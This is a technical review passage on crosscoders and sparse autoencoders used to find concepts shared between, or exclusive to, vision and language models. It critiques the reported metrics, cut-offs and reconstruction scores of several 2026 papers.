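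The cut-off for deciding that a latent belongs to only one model can also be very generous. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models from scratch, an ordinary "dense" network and a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. Using a measure similar to the relative norm, they counted 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 that belonged only to the dense model and 910 that belonged only to the mixture. But they counted a latent as belonging only to the mixture if its vector in the dense model was less than 60% as long as its vector in the mixture. They also found no clear separation into three groups, so moving the cut-off would change the counts.

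The axes of separately trained models are partly arbitrary, so a concept they share perfectly can still have perpendicular vectors. Chaudhari and colleagues found many latents whose vectors had similar lengths in both models but were nearly perpendicular. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share, which doesn't follow if the models were trained separately.

The remedy Chaudhari and colleagues tried probably causes a new artefact. It sets aside some latents as shared and gives each one the same vector in both models. For example, a shared concept might have the direction $(2,0)$ in one model and $(0,2)$ in the other. A latent with the vector $(1,1)$ in both can't represent it alone, but adding another latent with $(1,-1)$ in the first model and $(-1,1)$ in the second gives the right sums. The concept then takes up two latents, and the second has exactly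 opposite vectors in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues found latents whose vectors in the two models have a cosine near −1, which would almost never occur by chance, but they don't test this explanation.

DINO poses a further difficulty because its loss only partly determines the scale of its activations along each direction. If DINO's activations were ten times larger along one concept's direction, that concept's dictionary vector would have to be about ten times longer. The concept's latent could then change from "shared" to "DINO only" even though the information in DINO is the same.

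### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, decides in advance which latents belong to which model. It divides the latents into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B, and a shared set $I_S$:

$$\hat x^A=\sum_{k\in I_A\cup I_S} f_k\,d^A_k,\qquad \hat x^B=\sum_{k\in I_B\cup I_S} f_k\,d^B_k .$$

In the main experiment, each model had exclusive use of 5% of the 131,072 latents. A latent in $I_A$, the set reserved for model A, receives no training signal from model B's errors, so it can be learned even if it doesn't help B.

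In the artificial data, 102 of the 2,048 concepts belonged to only one model. A random linear map and a shift gave model B different coordinates. The new crosscoder found more of the 102 than the standard one did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some reserved latents matched a shared concept, and others matched no concept.

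False positives can arise when a model has more reserved latents than exclusive concepts. Suppose DINO has 100 reserved latents but only 20 concepts that CLIP lacks. The other 80 latents can still lower DINO's error by representing something common, such as grass, if the shared set has no room for it. CLIP may then represent grass with one of its own reserved latents, and grass will appear in both lists of exclusive concepts. Reserving latents thus reduces the risk of missing concepts that only one model has, but increases the risk of labeling shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a concept is worse than a false alarm.

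Real language models come with no list of true concepts, so the researchers checked their reserved latents differently. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They added the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's, and a third language model rated how similarly the two models' answers changed. Reserved latents got the highest exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided latents of the standard crosscoder. A high score can also mean that the linear map translated the direction badly, so it is stronger evidence for the lack of a linear correspondence between the models than for the lack of the concept in one of them.

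Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same distinction. Their clearest finding, which recurred in every training run, was a latent in Qwen for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. They conclude only that Llama has no matching direction with the same effect, and it may still represent those narratives in another way. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared with only two of three random seeds, and most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

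All of this evidence comes from language models, and the error rates may be quite different for vision encoders. CLIP and DINO also don't generate text, so a latent's effect can't be observed that way. The nearest equivalent would be to test whether a latent reserved for DINO can be predicted from CLIP's activations, as RSVC does for its concepts.

### Letting a gate divide the latents

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, apply a similar division to vision models. Their method, GB-SAE, learns which latents are shared instead of fixing the number beforehand. It also has a single shared dictionary for all models, whereas USAE, SPARC and crosscoders normally have one dictionary per model. Their main experiment uses DINOv2, SigLIP and the ImageNet classifier ViT, and works as follows:

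1. Multiply the activation $a_i$ of model $i$ by a fixed random matrix, which gives a vector $a'_i$ with 768 entries. If $a_i$ already has 768 entries, this only rotates or reflects it.
2. Compute a sparse code $z_i$ with one TopK encoder that all the models use. It has 6,144 latents, of which at most 32 are active for each patch.
3. Split the code with a gate $g$, which holds one learned number between 0 and 1 for each latent. The shared part is $z_i^{\text{sh}}=z_i\odot g$ and the private part is $z_i^{\text{pr}}=z_i\odot(1-g)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
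4. Decode the shared part with the shared dictionary and the private part with model $i$'s own dictionary:

$$\hat a'_i=z_i^{\text{sh}}D^{\text{sh}}+z_i^{\text{pr}}D_i^{\text{pr}} .$$

The loss has four terms:

$$L=L_{\text{total}}+0.5\,L_{\text{shared}}+1.3\,L_{\text{align}}+0.2\,L_{\text{gate}} .$$

$L_{\text{total}}$ is the squared error of the full reconstruction. $L_{\text{shared}}$ is the error when only the shared dictionary contributes, and including it stops the private dictionaries from producing the whole reconstruction. $L_{\text{gate}}$ is the average of $g_k(1-g_k)$ and pushes every gate value towards 0 or 1. $L_{\text{align}}$ compares the shared codes of two models for the same patch. Its main part is 1 minus their overlap. The overlap is the generalised Jaccard similarity from the SPARC experiments, computed on scaled strengths instead of label counts. For example, codes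 of $(0.5,0.5,0)$ and $(0.5,0,0.5)$ have an overlap of $0.5/1.5=0.33$. A smaller part penalises differences in strength where the codes overlap.

A high gate value doesn't by itself show that a concept is shared. If $g_k=0.9$, a tenth of the latent's strength still goes to the private dictionaries, and a private vector ten times as long could make up for that small weight. Each gate value also applies to every model, so the method can't mark a concept as shared by DINOv2 and SigLIP but missing from ViT. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the division between shared and private latents depends on the weight of $L_{\text{gate}}$, and that they have no principled way of choosing it. A count of each type would therefore partly reflect that choice.

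### What the shared part reconstructs

The paper reports these averages on ImageNet's validation images:

| Method | Code used | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | Model's own | 0.71 |
| USAE | Model's own | 0.61 |
| GB-SAE, both dictionaries | Model's own | 0.60 |
| SPARC | Model's own | 0.55 |
| GB-SAE, shared dictionary only | Model's own | 0.54 |
| SPARC | Another model's | 0.41 |
| USAE | Another model's | 0.20 |

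GB-SAE's score of 0.54 comes from a different test than the 0.41 and 0.20 in the last two rows. To reconstruct DINOv2, GB-SAE's shared dictionary receives a code computed from DINOv2 itself, whereas SPARC and USAE must use a code from SigLIP or ViT. Zhu and Luo still compare the three scores and conclude that their method is substantially better at what matters for a unified interpretation. The USAE they tested also scored lower than the original, whose published cross-reconstruction scores average 0.33 for the same three types of model.

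The 0.54 doesn't show that the models use the shared dictionary in the same way. Suppose that a patch has these three projected activations:

| | Projected activation |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | $(1,0,0)$ |
| SigLIP | $(0,1,0)$ |
| ViT | $(0,0,1)$ |

If all three models had the same code, the shared dictionary would return the same vector for each. The best such vector is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, which has a squared error of $\tfrac23$ for each model and, if the mean activations are zero, an $R^2$ of $\tfrac13$. Every reconstruction would be perfect if the models instead shared no latents and each used one of its own.

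The random projections make this example realistic, because random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In general, $N$ models with identical shared codes could reach an average $R^2$ of at most about $1/N$. The reported score is well above $\tfrac13$, so the shared codes must differ a lot between the models. When Zhu and Luo added a fourth model, the convolutional network ConvNeXt, the limit fell to $\tfrac14$, but the score was still about 0.54.

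The same geometry gives an estimate for the missing comparison. If the three models' activations have equal variance, a shared reconstruction that explains 54% of the variance in one model can explain an average of at most about 20% in the other two. On a like-for-like test, GB-SAE would therefore score at most about 0.20, compared with 0.20 for USAE and 0.41 for SPARC. This limit comes from using one dictionary after random projections, and doesn't mean that the models share so little.

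### How much do the shared codes overlap?

Zhu and Luo train the codes to overlap, but they report how well the shared reconstructions work for retrieval, not how much the codes overlap. They average an image's shared reconstruction in one model over the patches and look for the most similar reconstruction from another model. In the test with four models and 5,000 images, the same image ranked first in 3% of cases and in the top 50 in 21%, compared with 0.02% and 1% by chance.

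The 3% retrieval rate is clear evidence that the codes have something in common, but it suggests that the overlap is small or mostly covers features many images share. Identical codes would produce identical vectors, so retrieval would succeed almost every time. An image of the same class came first in 6% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

The other methods in this test could not have done well. One baseline searched with randomly projected activations and another with the private reconstructions, which nothing aligns across models, and both performed at chance. In another version of the test, Zhu and Luo trained a linear layer for retrieval. The projected activations alone then found the right image 96% of the time, compared with 99% for GB-SAE, so a linear map could already extract most of the information needed to match images. GB-SAE also used an average of the models' reconstructions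 in this version, which gave it information that a single model's activations lack.

The classification results have the same problem. GB-SAE's shared representation reached 86% accuracy on ImageNet, while the projected activations of the three models averaged 76%. But the paper gives a single score for GB-SAE rather than one per model, which suggests that this score also combines the models. ViT's projected activations alone reached 85%, so the shared dictionary may have added very little.

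The ablations support the idea that reconstruction and sharing conflict in this design. Giving more weight to $L_{\text{shared}}$ preserved the shared dictionary's reconstructions but made retrieval much worse, while giving more weight to $L_{\text{align}}$ made the reconstructions worse. A latent that fires only for DINOv2 is specific to that model, even if its gate is near 1. To identify the shared latents, one could record how often each latent with a gate near 1 fires in each model, as Thasarathan and colleagues did with firing entropy.

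In the paper's pictures, private latents emphasised geometry in DINOv2, visual prototypes related to language in SigLIP, and textures that identify classes in ViT, which fits earlier findings. These are selected examples, though, and the paper doesn't test whether the other models lack these concepts.

### Adding CLIP to a finished dictionary

Zhu and Luo also tested whether the dictionary works for a model it was not trained on. They froze the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary, and replaced the random projection with a trained linear layer for CLIP's image encoder. They also trained a private dictionary for CLIP. Together, the two dictionaries reached an $R^2$ of 0.83, and the shared one alone reached 0.48 to 0.50, depending on the weight of $L_{\text{shared}}$.

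The total of 0.83 is higher than for any model GB-SAE was trained on and than the 0.71 of separate SAEs. The trained layer could explain this if the score refers to the layer's output, because the layer can then raise the score by dropping whatever the dictionaries can't reconstruct. For example, if CLIP's activations vary along stripes and printed text but the dictionaries cover only stripes, the layer could set the text direction to zero and get a perfect score. The paper doesn't specify whether the reported $R^2$ compares the reconstruction with this output or with CLIP's original activations.

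The gap between 0.83 and 0.50 is also much larger than the 0.06 gap for the models used in training, so CLIP depends more on its private dictionary. An $R^2$ of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a control, because a trained linear layer could adapt CLIP to many dictionaries. Repeating the experiment with a shared dictionary of random vectors, and with one trained on DINOv2 alone, would show how much of the 0.5 depends on training the dictionary on several models.

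### Separate dictionaries for images and text

The opposite approach is to train a dictionary for each source of activations and match the latents afterwards. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue for this with images and captions within one CLIP-type model. A concept may have one direction $\phi$ in image embeddings and a different direction $\psi$ in caption embeddings, even though the two share a space, which makes it natural to train one SAE on both.

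If the SAE has enough latents, the best reconstruction uses separate ones for $\phi$ and $\psi$, and the concept "baseball" has one number for photographs and another for captions. If it has too few, it merges directions that lie close together, whether or not they mean the same thing. A loss that rewards matching codes can force $\phi$ and $\psi$ onto one latent, but the best single direction then lies halfway between them. When both have length 1, this loses a fraction

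$$\frac{1-\phi\cdot\psi}{2}$$

of the squared strength. For $\phi=(1,0)$ and $\psi=(0.6,0.8)$, the reconstruction of $\phi$ is $(0.8,0.4)$ and the loss is 0.2. For perpendicular directions it is 0.5, which is the $1/N$ limit for GB-SAE with two models. The proof covers a single concept in a simplified SAE, so it explains the conflict but doesn't predict how large it will be in practice.

To test whether the directions really differ, Lee and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the image and caption embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and two other models, then looked for pairs of image and caption latents that fire on matching images and captions. Even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 usually had different directions. One pair that responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine similarity of 0.58.

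Some of this difference probably comes from the SAEs, and training two of them on images alone would show how much. Lee and colleagues also prove that at least one concept must have two directions whenever matching images and captions have different embeddings. But the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. A photograph of a dog on grass captioned "my dog" violates this assumption, and the two embeddings could differ only because the caption leaves out the grass.

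### Results of matching afterwards

Lee and colleagues matched the latents of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, using correlations over image-caption pairs. This only renumbers the latents, so it leaves the reconstructions unchanged. They compared the method with a single SAE, the reward for similar codes that Dhimoïla and colleagues proposed, and a stronger penalty that pushes an image and its caption to use the same latents. All versions had the same number of parameters and used a mid-sized CLIP.

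| | Reconstruction error | Finding the caption for an image (%) | Finding the image for a caption (%) | ImageNet, zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| One SAE with reward | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| One SAE with stronger penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

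Matching more than doubles the retrieval scores of the best alternative. Without matching, the SAEs score almost zero, so the gain comes entirely from the matching. In another test, adding the image direction of a matched latent to an image's embedding led to pictures of the intended object more reliably than adding directions from the other methods.

The reconstruction results are less impressive. Separate SAEs have an error of 0.089 and a single SAE has 0.090, so different directions add very little error at this size. The reward for similar codes also barely increased the error. Only the stronger penalty clearly increased it as predicted, and that penalty gave the best zero-shot accuracy. All the codes lose a lot of information. The best zero-shot score is 26.6%, while a larger CLIP reached 76.6% with its ordinary embeddings.

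### Does matching find fewer shared concepts than joint training?

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for four language models with about a billion parameters each. Its method resembles SPARC, with two changes. First, it scales each model's scores before adding them, so that no model dominates the choice of latents. Second, in half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model's scores determine the latents for all four, to prepare each model for later use on its own.

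When latents were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Its latents correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. Of the 128 latents selected for each word or word fragment, an average of 59 were the same in all four models.

These results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' argument against merging directions, which applies to GB-SAE's shared dictionary but not to SharedSAE, SPARC or a USAE. SharedSAE has a separate dictionary for each model, so a concept can have a different direction in each, and only its index has to match.

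Ognev and colleagues also ran a test that the SPARC experiments on vision models lack. After training SPARC on the language models, they selected latents for each model separately instead of jointly. The average explained variance fell from 73.2% to 61.3%, and Gemma's fell from 63.1% to 25.1%. SPARC had the highest correlations between models under joint selection, but SharedSAE had the highest under separate selection. So at least in language models, part of SPARC's agreement came from joint selection. This makes it more likely that joint selection also contributed to SPARC's high agreement between CLIP and DINO, although the test would have to be repeated on those models.

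It is harder to say which approach better estimates how much models share. Matching separate SAEs probably misses some shared concepts, while joint training can make latents agree where the models' own concepts differ slightly. Ognev and colleagues found that their shared latents had only moderately similar roles across models. Scores for how a latent relates to a model's input had an average correlation of 0.52 across models, and scores for how it relates to the output had an average correlation of 0.48.

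Neither approach can establish by itself that a concept is specific to one model. A candidate concept must also reappear across repeated SAE training runs, and a linear probe on the other model must fail to detect it.
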